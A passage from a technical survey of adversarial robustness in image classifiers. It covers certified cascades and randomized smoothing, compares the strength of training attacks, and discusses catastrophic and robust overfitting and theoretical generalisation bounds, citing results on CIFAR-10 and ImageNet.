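With β = 10% and a target of 10% robust error, the theorem requires 30 rounds with an ordinary error of at most 0.5% in each. The bound on robust error is then 0.005/0.1 + 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09.

Mangal and colleagues include this construction among the cascades they criticise, but their counterexample doesn't refute the theorem. The doubled budget prevents the attacker from removing a certificate. If a classifier's label is constant within 2ε of an image, it is also constant within ε of any point the attacker can reach, so the classifier never abstains there. The attacker can still use an earlier classifier that mislabels the original image, as in the counterexample. The theorem's first term accounts for such images, which is why ordinary error has to be so low. The theorem limits the average error over all inputs but doesn't certify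 the cascade's answer on any particular input.

The doubled budget is sometimes necessary. Blum and colleagues describe a problem where a learner can be robust on half of the inputs at the original budget, but no learner can bring the robust error below one half. They note that standard boosting works without the doubling when learners are robust on more than half of the inputs.

Low ordinary error is hard to achieve in practice, and every classifier after the first has to achieve it on the inputs where the earlier ones failed. Blum and colleagues relax the limit to β/6, or about 1.7% in the example, by adding a second layer of boosting. The residual network of Wong and colleagues had an ordinary error of 31.72% on the full CIFAR-10 test set, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for cascades of similar networks.

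The same reasoning can also certify individual answers, at least with exact certifiers. The cascade's answer is safe if the classifier that gives it can certify it at 2ε and all earlier classifiers assign the same label to the original input. If the input then changes by at most ε, no earlier classifier can certify a different label, and the answering classifier can still certify its label at ε. But certificates are much harder to get at larger budgets. The networks that Melis and colleagues trained had a certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255.

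### Certifying the choice between classifiers

Another remedy is to certify the choice of which network to use. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) introduced ACE, which combines a certifiable network with an ordinary, more accurate one. A selector sends each image to one of the two. ACE issues a certificate only if the selector's choice and the certifiable network's label are both certified, meaning that an attacker within the budget can change neither. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, ACE had 90.1% ordinary accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy.

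Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended the idea to larger networks with randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the top label has a probability of at least p_A and no other has more than p_B, the label can't change within the Euclidean distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

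where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The probabilities come from samples, so these certificates hold with high confidence, not with certainty.

Their system, ACES, smooths the selector as well, and proceeds in one of three ways:

- If the selector certifiably chooses the smoothed network, return that network's label with the smaller of the two distances.
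- If it certifiably chooses the ordinary network, return that network's label without a certificate.
- If neither choice has a certificate, return a label only if the two networks agree on it.

The selector chooses the smoothed network when that network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold raises one kind of accuracy and lowers the other, as these ImageNet results show.

| System | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at distance 1.0 |
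|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network only | 83.4% | 0% |
| ACES, strict threshold | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| ACES, looser threshold | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| Smoothed network only | 57.2% | 42.2% |

Wong and colleagues wanted a cascade to certify more images than a single network could. These systems can't do that, because they certify an image only if the certifiable network also certifies it. The second network improves ordinary accuracy but somewhat lowers certified accuracy.

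More recent work avoids switching between classifiers in other ways. *CEAR* (2026) merges the outputs of several smoothed networks, using a geometric median or a weighted combination, instead of consulting them in order. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) runs several verifiers in order on a single classifier. Faster verifiers run first, and slower, more precise ones handle the wrong labels that the faster ones could not rule out. This is sound because all the verifiers check the same classifier, so running another can add a proof but cannot change the classifier's prediction.

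A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit earlier certification programs for a class of robust networks. Some of those programs used approximate algorithms that do not guarantee a valid bound. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved the program itself correct.

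Single networks now outperform even the invalid results claimed for cascades. The residual cascade was reported to have 63.59% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 64.07% ordinary accuracy. The certifiable network of Melis and colleagues has 65.08% certified accuracy and 79.21% ordinary accuracy, with only seven layers. Its training combines a bound on the worst case with a second loss that trains its outputs on adversarial examples to match those of an adversarially trained network on clean images. Recent methods mix the two kinds of loss because training on bounds alone restricts the network too much. Wong and colleagues hoped to solve this problem by adding more networks.

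## Weaker and stronger training attacks compared on held-out data

Adversarial training without robustness certificates requires choosing an attack to train against. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard. A stronger attack approximates it more closely but usually takes more computation, which is worthwhile only if the added robustness carries over to new inputs.

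### What makes an attack stronger

An attacker can search more thoroughly within a fixed perturbation budget by taking more gradient steps, restarting from several random points and keeping the best result, or following a loss that leads more reliably to a mistake. Against a pair of classifiers, the attacker can also target both together. All of these bring the attack closer to finding the worst perturbation within the budget.

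Raising the perturbation budget changes the training objective. Training at 12/255 includes perturbations that an attacker limited to 8/255 cannot use. Papers tend to call both changes "a stronger attack", but they can affect the trained model in opposite ways.

In tests on trained models, adding steps to an attack soon stops making it much stronger. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a small number of PGD steps on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that going from 40 steps to 200 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.13%. On ImageNet, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), plain PGD typically comes within 1% of the result from RobustBench's set of attacks, which needs much more computation.

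An attack can find more adversarial examples by using a better loss. PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) takes the difference between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score, then divides it by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) compares 100-step attacks with different losses on the same robust networks. Its hybrid attack starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR, and the targeted attack tries several wrong classes in turn. The table gives robust accuracy on test images at 8/255 and the running time of each attack.

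| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s | 44.06% | 213 s |
| DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 39.59% | 216 s |
| Hybrid | 67.44% | 275 s | 38.94% | 215 s |
| Targeted | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 38.81% | 1,241 s |

With the same amount of computation, the hybrid attack finds 2.8 percentage points more errors than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 points more on CIFAR-100. The targeted attack takes about six or seven times as long and finds less than 0.2 points more. Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not train any networks on these attacks, so the table shows how much a cross-entropy attack misses, but not whether training on a better attack would help.

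For sets of classifiers, the choice of attack changes measured robust accuracy by a similar amount. Dbouk and Shanbhag used several attacks on a set of five ResNet-20s trained with BARRE, each equally likely to be drawn. Robust accuracy was 59.53% under a one-step attack on the whole set, 49.75% under the expected-loss PGD that BARRE uses in training, and 47.35% under the strongest version of ARC.

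### Three parts of the held-out error

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy. For a trained model, the robust error on held-out data under a strong evaluation attack is the sum of three parts:

held-out error = training error + missed error + generalisation gap.

- The training error is the share of training images on which the training attack still succeeds.
- The missed error is the further share of training images on which only the evaluation attack succeeds.
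- The generalisation gap is the held-out error minus the error on training images, both under the evaluation attack.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) usually measures the gap with ten-step PGD, which is standard and gives stable results.

A stronger training attack with the same budget should reduce the missed error, because it finds perturbations that the weaker attack does not. The gap may widen, narrow or stay the same. In the invented figures below, the stronger attack reduces the missed error by six points and widens the gap by ten.

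| Training attack | Training error | Missed error | Generalisation gap | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20% | 7% | 25% | 52% |
| Stronger | 18% | 1% | 35% | 54% |

Training with the stronger attack lowers the error under the evaluation attack from 27% to 19% on the training images but raises it slightly on new images. If the gap between training and held-out error had stayed at 25 percentage points, the held-out error would have fallen to 44%.

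In real training, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images can be much larger than the error PGD misses. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and reached 94.67% robust accuracy on the training images after 1,000 epochs. A network of the same design had 46.20% robust accuracy on test images under 20-step PGD after 200 epochs. These figures come from different stages of training, but they suggest a gap of tens of points, compared with a few points for the error PGD misses.

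The breakdown works best when the training and evaluation attacks have the same budget. If the training attack has a larger budget, it can succeed on images where the evaluation attack cannot, so the missed error can be negative.

### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can leave large errors that the training attack misses. *SORA* (2026) describes how, during catastrophic overfitting, robustness to the one-step training attack rises quickly while robustness to multi-step attacks disappears. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this sudden collapse with the gradual decline of robust overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the particular attack used in training.

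Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. In three runs, robust accuracy collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. From one saved copy to the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.

After the collapse, the one-step attack no longer worked. The cosine similarity between its direction and that of a PGD attack had fallen from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two directions were unrelated. The network was in effect training on clean images, which explains why its clean accuracy improved. Even three-step PGD did not reveal the problem. Accuracy under that attack rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD fooled the network on nearly every image.

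Pan also tested why training does not repair the damage. The training code keeps a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The one-step training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness to ten-step PGD. Training on the one-step loss alone therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back towards the robust average.

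Another remedy, besides a random starting point, is to use larger random noise without clipping it back to the budget. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD drops more than eight points below its best value. The table compares these methods with multi-step training by their robust accuracy on test images under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over several runs. All figures except Pan's own come from an earlier benchmark with the same training setup.

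| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| FGSM with larger noise | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| Pan's one-step method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark uses the saved copy of the model that did best on validation images, which usually comes from before the collapse. Adding a random start helps but is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.08 for multi-step PGD.

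Pan's method matches multi-step training with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 and slightly beats it on the other two datasets. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two for multi-step PGD. This is good evidence that a robust network does not need a multi-step training attack, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the attack, because Pan's method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, and the PGD baselines do not. Of the two plainest methods, multi-step PGD beats FGSM by 7.1 points on CIFAR-10, and averaging the weights adds another 6.2.

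The reset is not completely dependable either. None of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs with the reset collapsed, compared with two of four without it, but four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. Pan also describes a collapsed run that kept a high validation score under ten-step PGD while its robustness on test images disappeared. No check on the validation images would have detected the collapse.

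### More steps and other losses

Once the training attack takes several steps, adding more has a smaller effect. *TAET* (2025) compared training with 5 to 40 PGD steps on data in which some classes have many more images than others. Accuracy under attack generally improved with more steps and peaked at 30, while clean accuracy stayed between 73% and 79%. An epoch took 54 seconds with 5 steps, 85 with 10, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40. The paper recommends 10 steps as a compromise.

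Some methods begin training with a weak attack and gradually strengthen it to the usual level. Wang and colleagues point out that later work found these schedules hardly improve robustness as measured by AutoAttack.

Changing the loss also has mixed results. TRADES, a common alternative to plain PGD training, adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its altered copy, and its attack searches for the alteration that maximizes this difference. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods under AutoAttack at 8/255. "Best" is the saved version of the network that did best on validation images, and "final" is the network at the end of training.

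| Dataset and network | PGD, best | TRADES, best | PGD, final | TRADES, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 47.51% | 48.09% | 42.31% | 46.40% |
| CIFAR-10, wide, 34 layers | 51.94% | 52.76% | 45.87% | 45.62% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 24.84% | 24.21% | 19.80% | 23.06% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 18 layers | 17.29% | 16.55% | 14.19% | 15.99% |

For the best saved copies, TRADES gains less than a point on CIFAR-10 and loses less than a point on the other datasets. On the three smaller networks, it does much better at the end of training, so its main benefit there is that the networks lose less robustness late in training. This is probably due to a smaller generalisation gap rather than a smaller missed error. But TRADES changes the training loss as well as the attack, so these differences cannot be attributed to the attack alone.

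### Training a second classifier on the stronger attack

BARRE offers the most direct test for classifiers trained in sequence. It uses expected-loss PGD rather than ARC as the training attack "for better generalization performance", and the paper explains this choice with an experiment on two randomized pairs of ResNet-20s for CIFAR-10.

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained one classifier with ordinary PGD, froze it, and used it as the first classifier in both pairs. They then trained a second classifier for each pair for 100 epochs, one on expected-loss PGD against the pair and the other on ARC against the pair. During training, they evaluated both pairs on the test images, with and without an attack. The attack was always ARC, which should have favoured the pair trained on it.

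The pair trained on ARC was significantly more accurate than the other pair on clean test images but much less robust. On the training images, however, its robust accuracy was much higher. Dbouk and Shanbhag plot the test results but give no figures for the training images. They suggest that the adversarial examples ARC produces during training do not generalise well to the test set.

The invented table shows this pattern, with better robustness on training images and worse robustness on new ones. A mismatch between training and evaluation attacks cannot explain it, because the less robust pair was trained and evaluated against the same attack. The pair's generalisation gap, measured with ARC, must have been larger.

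The reason for the larger gap is less clear. The second classifier may have memorised how to resist perturbations of particular training images. It may also have learned to make ARC fail on those images without becoming robust to other attacks, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. The higher clean accuracy fits the second explanation, since Pan saw the same rise when the one-step attack stopped working. Running ordinary PGD on the training images would help distinguish the two explanations. If PGD still fooled the second classifier on many of those images, its robustness was specific to ARC.

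The experiment shows that the strongest available evaluation attack can be the wrong one to train on. It covers only one network design and one dataset, so it does not show that ARC is always a poor training attack. The potential benefit of training on ARC was also small. On the finished five-member set, the strongest version of ARC found only 2.4 points more errors on test images than expected-loss PGD, so even a modest increase in the gap between training and test results could cancel the benefit.

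### A larger budget

*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested networks trained at a range of perturbation budgets, attacking each with 20-step PGD at several strengths. The 18-layer network with the largest training budget had up to 8% more error than the best network, even though a larger budget also covers every smaller perturbation.

Wang and colleagues got better results by raising the budget only late in training. They view adversarial training as a game between attacker and trainer, and argue that robust overfitting starts when the trainer gets too far ahead. This happens when the learning rate drops, usually to a tenth of its previous value, because smaller updates let the network fit finer details of the training images.

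To check this, they collected adversarial examples that had fooled a network at epoch 60 and tested the same network on them after epoch 150. When the learning rate stayed constant, the network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. When the learning rate dropped, the network classified most of them correctly, but this did not improve its robustness on test images.

A stronger attacker can restore the balance between attacker and classifier. Wang and colleagues trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255 until the learning rate dropped, then raised both the perturbation budget and the number of steps. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 test images for networks with averaged weights, all evaluated at 8/255. The first row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not mean much.

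| Later budget and steps | Clean accuracy, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 10 steps | 83.50% | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| 10/255, 12 steps | 80.66% | 50.89% | 46.13% |
| 12/255, 15 steps | 78.17% | 50.99% | 47.66% |
| 14/255, 17 steps | 73.92% | 50.28% | 48.53% |
| 16/255, 20 steps | 69.51% | 49.58% | 48.53% |

The best robust accuracy rises by 1.1 points at 12/255 and then falls. Final robust accuracy improves more, by up to 4.7 points, because the networks lose less robustness late in training. But clean accuracy drops by more than five points at 12/255 and by 14 at 16/255.

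The steps and the budget rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The budget probably mattered more, because PGD gains little from extra steps. A larger budget makes the training examples harder to fit, which limits memorisation. A more thorough search at 8/255 does not necessarily limit memorisation, and in the BARRE experiment it seems to have increased it.

The benefit also shrinks when other measures already limit overfitting. Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, lowers the learning rate less sharply and penalises the network for moving away from its running average. A second version, ReBAT++, adds a 12-step attack at 10/255 after the learning rate drops.

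| Dataset and network | ReBAT, AutoAttack | ReBAT++, AutoAttack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 51.13% | 51.49% | −3.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, wide, 34 layers | 54.78% | 54.80% | −3.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 27.60% | 27.49% | −3.7 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 18 layers | 20.54% | 20.67% | −3.2 points |

In these tests, the stronger attack changed the best robust accuracy by between −0.11 and +0.36 points and always lowered clean accuracy by more than three points. Most of its earlier advantage therefore seems to come from limiting overfitting, which other methods can do with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

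Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack, from no attack to 25-step PGD at 20/255. Robust overfitting was worst at about 10/255 and milder for both weaker and stronger attacks, which contradicts the earlier belief that it always gets worse as the attack gets stronger. In their account, weak attacks leave little for the network to memorise, and very strong ones produce examples that it cannot memorise.

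### Few images and attacks on the class signal

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found that weaker training attacks can work better than stronger ones when the training set is small and the attacks are "directed". Directed attacks remove some of the information that identifies the class, for example by covering part of an object or darkening a bird against its background, but a person can still recognise the object.

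The theorem covers a simple linear problem. Each input has d values. The first is +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the rest are random noise. The attacker can change only the first value. The classifier trains on fewer than d examples, so it can separate the classes partly by fitting the noise.

Adversarial training moves each example towards the other class by the training budget ε, so the useful value shrinks from r/2 to r/2 − ε while the noise stays the same. The classifier then gives less weight to the useful value and more to the noise. Its robust error on new data is

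Φ( −(r/2 − ε)/φ ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and φ is a positive number that does not depend on ε. The error therefore rises with every increase in the training budget. In one of the paper's settings, with r = 12, 1,000 input values, 50 examples and an attacker who can change the first value by 4, φ is about 2.2. The formula then gives a robust error of about 0.4% after ordinary training and 19% after adversarial training with the attacker's own budget of 4.

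The theorem is about the budget, but Clarysse and colleagues also varied how thoroughly the attack searched at a fixed budget. They trained an 18-layer network on 500 CIFAR-10 images against an attack that blacks out a two-by-two-pixel square. Trying every position would take about 900 runs of the network per image. The training attack instead used the gradient to pick the K most promising positions and tried only those. The evaluation attack tried every position.

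As K increased, the attack changed the network's prediction on fewer test images, but the network misclassified more clean ones. The second effect was larger, so robust error rose. For these small training sets, the search that used the least computation produced the most robust network.

Adversarial training also did worse than no adversarial training on the other networks tested. With K = 4, it raised robust error by two to eight percentage points on four designs. For an 11-layer network, the share of images on which the attack changed the answer fell from 43% to 34%, but error on clean images rose from 40% to 48% and robust error rose from 55% to 63%.

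On a task of telling water birds from land birds under changes in lighting, adversarial training produced less robust classifiers than ordinary training with fewer than about 200 training images, and more robust ones with more. Stopping early reduced the harm but did not remove it. With 20 images and both methods stopped at their best point, robust error was 33.5% for adversarial training and 29.1% for ordinary training.

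These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who used the full CIFAR-10 training set and perturbations that leave the object visible. In their experiments, a larger budget limited memorisation, and the networks still had enough images to learn from. With 500 images and part of each object hidden, the main drawback of a stronger attack is that the network learns less about the classes.

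That explanation does not fit the BARRE experiment. The stronger attack raised accuracy on clean test images there, whereas Clarysse and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall. Both experiments show that a more thorough search can reduce held-out robustness, but the cause probably differs.

### Exact and approximate bounds in certified training

In certified training, a trainer can use more computation to bring the certifier's bound closer to the true worst case, but the result on new data is just as uncertain as with a stronger attack.

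Wong and colleagues compared an exact calculation of their bound with a random estimate that takes less computation. The bound includes a sum of absolute values over all the input values, and the exact calculation must send a separate example through the network for each one. The computation can then grow with the square of the network's size. The estimate instead sends a fixed number of random vectors through the network and takes the median of the results, so its computation grows only in proportion to the network's size. Wong and colleagues used the estimate for training and the exact calculation for the final test.

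Wong and colleagues could easily run exact training only on handwritten digits, with a small network and a budget of 0.1. When they used fewer random vectors, the training and test error curves were closer together. They attribute this to random variation in the estimate, which makes it harder for the network to overfit the training images.

The smaller gap did not make the network more robust. Provable error on test images was 4.48% with exact training and 4.99% with 50 random vectors, a difference of about 50 digits in 10,000. Training with ten vectors gave a similar test error to exact training, and it took less than a minute per epoch and under 700 megabytes of memory. Exact training of the same network had previously taken hours and needed gigabytes. The estimate saved a lot of computation for a small loss of robustness, but this does not show that less exact bounds train better models.

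It also does not quite compare tight bounds with loose ones, because a loose bound always overestimates the worst loss, whereas the random estimate can be too high or too low. Melis and colleagues come closer to the question, because they mixed the bound with a loss on adversarial examples and certified many more images than Wong and colleagues did with bounds alone. Other improvements were made in the eight years between the two, so relaxing the bound can explain only part of the difference.

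## Why robustness learned on training examples can fail on new ones

Rice and colleagues discovered that classifiers can lose robustness on new images late in adversarial training, which is called robust overfitting. They found this by repeating the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error on the test images reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling.

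The same thing happened on every dataset tested. In the table, "best" is the point in training with the lowest robust error on test images, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
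| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

The loss of robustness is 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 22.8 on ImageNet, but the ImageNet figure is less reliable. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues took a published model with 66.4% robust error and trained it further. Its error then fluctuated widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. Picking the lowest error from such a noisy curve exaggerates the loss.

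Ordinary deep learning rarely has this problem. A large network can fit every training image and still improve on new ones, so people usually train for as long as they can. During adversarial training on the three smaller datasets, clean error kept falling slightly while robust error rose. The networks were still getting better at recognising objects in new images, but attacks could change their answers more easily.

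Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths, and all of them lost robustness late in training. The widest networks were the most robust, both at their best point and at the end, so excess capacity does not explain the decline.

A weak training attack is not the cause of robust overfitting either, since it occurs with training attacks of very different strength. Robust overfitting appears only on new images, even under the attack used in training, whereas a stronger attack exposes catastrophic overfitting on the training images themselves. In one-step training with a step small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. With TRADES, it rose from 45.0% to 50.6%. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025) reports the same pattern with three-step PGD.

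Wang and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the sudden drop in the learning rate. However, Rice and colleagues found that it still occurred when they lowered the rate gradually. On SVHN, it began before any drop. The SVHN run started at a rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 run reached only at epoch 100, so a low learning rate may be enough to cause robust overfitting without a sudden change.

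### Memorised labels

Training labels are normally "one-hot", giving probability 1 to one class and 0 to all the others. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, argue that such labels are wrong for some adversarial examples. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and the attack pushes them closer still. Suppose an attacked picture of a cat looks 60% like a cat and 40% like a dog. The label still gives "cat" a probability of 1, and the network may be able to fit that label only by memorising the picture. The attack can therefore add noise to the labels even when every original image was labelled correctly.

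Dong and colleagues first checked whether networks can memorise images under attack. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so the network could learn the labels only by memorising individual images, and trained against ten-step PGD at 8/255. With TRADES, the network learned to give nearly every attacked image its random label. PGD training failed to converge, but it did converge when they started with the loss on clean images and shifted gradually to the loss on attacked ones, so the network had enough capacity.

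This shows that networks can memorise, but not that memorising causes robust overfitting when the labels are correct. Two other experiments test this more directly by varying the suspected cause. In one, Dong and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with it. But they added this noise themselves, so the experiment does not measure how much label noise an ordinary perturbation creates. At 8/255 a person can usually still name the object, so the perturbation probably creates little noise except on images that were already ambiguous.

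In the other experiment, they penalised overconfident predictions, which removed most of the robust overfitting. The label explanation predicts this result. But a penalty on confidence makes the training images harder to fit in general, so it would probably reduce the overfitting whatever the cause.

### Easy and hard training examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, looked for the training examples that cause robust overfitting. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255 and tested each network at the budget used to train it. Robust overfitting appeared only at the larger budgets. They call adversaries with small budgets "weak" and those with large budgets "strong", regardless of how thoroughly the attack searches.

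With a small budget, most training examples had a small loss. With a large one, there were many examples with small losses and many with large ones. Either group might be the cause, so Yu and colleagues removed each in turn at a budget of 8/255:

- Without the large-loss examples, which they removed from about epoch 100, the network still overfitted badly.
- Without the small-loss examples, which they removed from the beginning, robust overfitting disappeared.

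Most of the effect came from examples whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network was by then so robust that the attack barely affected these examples, and that further training on them therefore did harm.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation. But dropping each example from training as soon as the network fits it well keeps the training loss from getting close to zero, which would prevent overfitting under almost any explanation, including memorised labels.

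The first result is more informative. If images with misleading labels were the main problem, they should have had large losses before the network memorised them, and removing high-loss images at epoch 100 should have helped. It did not help noticeably, which is evidence against the label explanation but does not rule it out, because some ambiguous images may already have had moderate or small losses by then.

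### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes that, late in training, the network relies less on useful features that classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "truck" and "automobile". They help the network rule out "cat" and "bird", but they also raise the score for "automobile" when the image shows a truck. Once the training loss is low, the easiest way to lower it further is to rely less on wheels and more on features that only trucks have. If an attacker then disturbs those features in a new image, the network has little other evidence that it shows a truck.

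To test this, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* measures how much a network uses the same features for different classes. The network's score for class i is a sum over features, g₁Wᵢ₁ + g₂Wᵢ₂ + …, where gⱼ is the strength of feature j in the image and Wᵢⱼ is its weight for that class. Averaging each term over attacked test images of class i gives a vector for that class. If the vectors for two classes point in similar directions, the network uses many of the same features for both.

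In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, this similarity rose until epoch 108, when the network was most robust, then fell considerably by the end. With other datasets, network designs and kinds of perturbation, the most robust version also used more shared features than the final one.

The pattern is consistent, but it is a correlation, and memorising the training images could cause both the loss of shared features and the loss of robustness. One experiment changed the labels, taking them from another network, which can give a truck some probability of being an automobile. With these labels, the shared features hardly declined and robust overfitting was milder. But the experiment changed the features only indirectly, so it supports the explanation of Dong and colleagues just as well.

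Each new set of weights leads to different perturbations, so the network in effect trains on a new distribution of images at every stage. In an earlier paper, Tian and Mao (2023) found that robust overfitting was also correlated with these distributions becoming harder to generalise from. This growing difficulty may be a cause of the decline or just another way of measuring it.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

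These explanations don't explain the large gap that already exists when the network is at its best. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers a reason, using classes that each follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

In a simple version of their example, each input has d values. The average input of class +1 is a vector θ whose entries are all +1 or −1, and the average input of class −1 is −θ. Each value has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The learner reverses the signs of the inputs from class −1 and averages all n training inputs. This average, w, estimates θ with an error of about σ/√n in each entry. The classifier labels a new input x by the sign of the weighted sum w·x.

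An attacker who can change each value by ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The two error rates are therefore

clean error = Φ( −w·θ / (σ‖w‖₂) )

robust error = Φ( −(w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w and Φ is the normal distribution function. Take d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. Typical results are then as follows.

| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error |
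|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | nearly 0 | 71% |
| 10 | nearly 0 | 0.4% |

One training example is enough to classify clean inputs well, because the errors in w have random signs and mostly cancel when summed over 10,000 values. An attacker chooses the sign of every change, so the same errors add up instead of cancelling. A learner who knew θ exactly would have almost no robust error, so the failure is due only to a lack of data.

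The gap between the number of training examples needed for clean accuracy and for robustness grows with the number of input values, d. If σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one example is still enough to classify clean inputs accurately, but robustness requires a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d. For a fixed ε, 100 times as many input values therefore require about ten times as many examples. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) describes the bounds of Schmidt and colleagues as tight, so replacing averaging with a better learning rule would not remove the need for extra examples.

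The attacker in this example always finds the worst perturbation, so the result concerns the perturbation budget and the amount of data, not how well the training attack finds such perturbations. The example also doesn't model the course of training, so it can explain a large gap but not why robustness declines late in training.

### Complexity bounds

Many theoretical results limit the gap for every classifier in a family at once, such as all linear classifiers whose weights stay below a certain size. They typically have the form

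robust loss on new data ≤ robust loss on training data + C/√n,

where C measures how flexible the family is. As Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, point out, such bounds do not depend on the training algorithm. C is therefore the same whether the trainer used one attack step or fifty.

A more thorough training attack can lower the first term on the right, which improves the bound. But the actual gap could still widen without violating the bound, so this is weak support for using stronger attacks.

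These results also apply poorly to real networks. According to Tian and Mao, some assume that the trainer solves the inner maximisation perfectly, which is possible only for simple models. Dong and colleagues tested several recently proposed complexity measures on adversarially trained networks, including some trained on random labels, and found that the measures did not explain robust generalisation.

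### Stability bounds and the budget

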